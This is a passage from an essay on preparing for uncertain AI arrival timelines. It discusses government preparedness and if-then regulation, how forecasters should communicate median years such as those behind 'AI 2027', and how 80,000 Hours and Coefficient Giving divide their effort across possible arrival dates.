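Of the resources that preparation requires, staff are the hardest to spare, mainly because experts are scarce. Winter and Bullock would let governments spend almost without limit on preparation, on the grounds that a 5% chance of improving so large a transition justifies the money. That may be right about money, but a specialist who waits in a ministry for an emergency that comes in 2045 is not working for a testing body or a university in the meantime. The reserve corps they propose, made up of private-sector experts whom the government could call on in a crisis, would reduce this problem. Less expertise is also wasted if officials have other duties while they wait. When COVID arrived, some of the people who proved useful had spent years on pandemic plans, while others had no special preparation but were in the right post and reacted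 quickly.

Laws are harder to undo than hiring decisions, so how a legislature writes them affects how much it will regret them. One option is an "if-then" rule, which takes effect only when a stated trigger occurs, such as a model passing a test of its ability to help build biological weapons. If the trigger never occurs, the rule imposes almost no burden. But the rule can fail if the trigger is badly chosen. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Winter and Bullock would let a regulator set and update such definitions, although that gives unelected officials more power.

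They also left out the powers that would help most in a sudden emergency, such as a wider Defense Production Act, which lets the US president direct private industry. They feared that a government would abuse these powers, and pointed to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026. In that dispute, the government appeared to use wartime powers to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. Their plan is therefore weakest if AI arrives very soon. They accept that preparation may stop being enough once the danger is imminent, and that most of it would be unnecessary if AI progress stalled.

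The balance has since moved, at least for Anthropic's leaders. In June 2026 Amodei worried that the first policy responses were at least a year behind AI's progress. By November he was asking for compulsory testing. His co-founder Clark had listed it 20 months earlier among the measures they might regret.

### When a named year passes

Clark's fear that policymakers will ignore the next warning applies to dates as well as to demonstrations. If a forecaster names a median year, there is by definition a 50% chance that the year will end without the event having happened. That chance can be higher if the forecaster names the most likely year instead. In Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026, the most likely year was 2028, and there was a 73% chance that it would end without the event having happened. Ord notes that academics may mean a median when they name a year, but most people take it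 as the date after which they may start to complain.

He expects this to happen in 2027. The well-known scenario *AI 2027* was meant as an illustration, but news outlets often reported it as a firm prediction. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the group began writing. It had moved to 2028 by the time the draft was nearly final, and changing the date would have meant a lot of rewriting, according to one of his co-authors. Even the highest of the group's latest estimates, a 65% chance of AI better than top experts before 2028, leaves about a one-in-three chance that 2027 ends without it.

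One reader of Ord's essay thought a date between 2028 and 2030 would have kept the scenario relevant for longer. Another defended the early date, arguing that people should hear about a serious risk that could come much sooner than they expect, even if it is less than 50% likely. A forecaster can serve both aims by giving the probability along with the year. For a general audience, Ord suggests saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. A planner could be more exact and report a one-in-four chance by the end of 2029, an even chance by the end of 2034 and a three-in-four chance by mid-2044, so that the forecast wouldn't be discredited when any one date passed.

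### How advisers and funders divided their effort

In April 2025, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours announced in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would put its active effort into helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but now it planned to do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI. It kept its older articles online and continued to list other jobs on its job board, though with a higher bar. It acknowledged that it was "taking a bet" that might not pay off.

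80,000 Hours bet mainly on AI as a cause, and much less on a particular year. Its announcement originally referred to AGI by 2030. After January 2026 the organisation changed this to "within the next decade", explaining that it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, with a probability below half for each period. Its current strategy says only that AI will probably be able to do most economically valuable intellectual work by 2040, and perhaps much sooner. 80,000 Hours (2026) chose 2040 as a conservative date so that the page would not go out of date, and warns readers not to take it as the organisation's latest forecast.

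80,000 Hours hedges against uncertain timelines by addressing people of different ages. Its website is aimed mostly at the younger part of a group aged roughly 18 to 45, while its advisers and video team try to reach the whole range. It reasons that older people can often contribute sooner, while younger people are more willing to change careers. In an interview with the organisation, its co-founder Benjamin Todd described three scenarios to plan for, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades.

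A commenter, untanglerfish, wanted 80,000 Hours to commit in advance to returning to its broader work if investment in AI fell below a stated sum or models had not reached a stated benchmark by 2030. The organisation had promised to identify signs that the strategy was failing, but did not name any in its announcement. Publishing them would have made the strategy easier to reverse and let charities in other fields know when they might expect help again.

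In 2025, Claire Zabel started a team at Coefficient Giving that works on what to do if transformative AI comes within the next few years. The team both looks for projects and carries them out, according to Coefficient Giving's page *Claire Zabel*. The foundation says its other AI teams, which cover subjects such as governance and technical safety, hedge across arrival dates. It has not said what share of its planned $1 billion for 2026 goes to Zabel's team, so outsiders can't tell how strongly it leans towards early arrival.

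Its individual grants are a mixture. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Irving, who expects superintelligence within two to three years. It has recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. It also approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who is setting up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, only 12 days after a first conversation. Ord worries about slow projects like founding an institute, and a fast decision gives this one a better chance of being ready in time.
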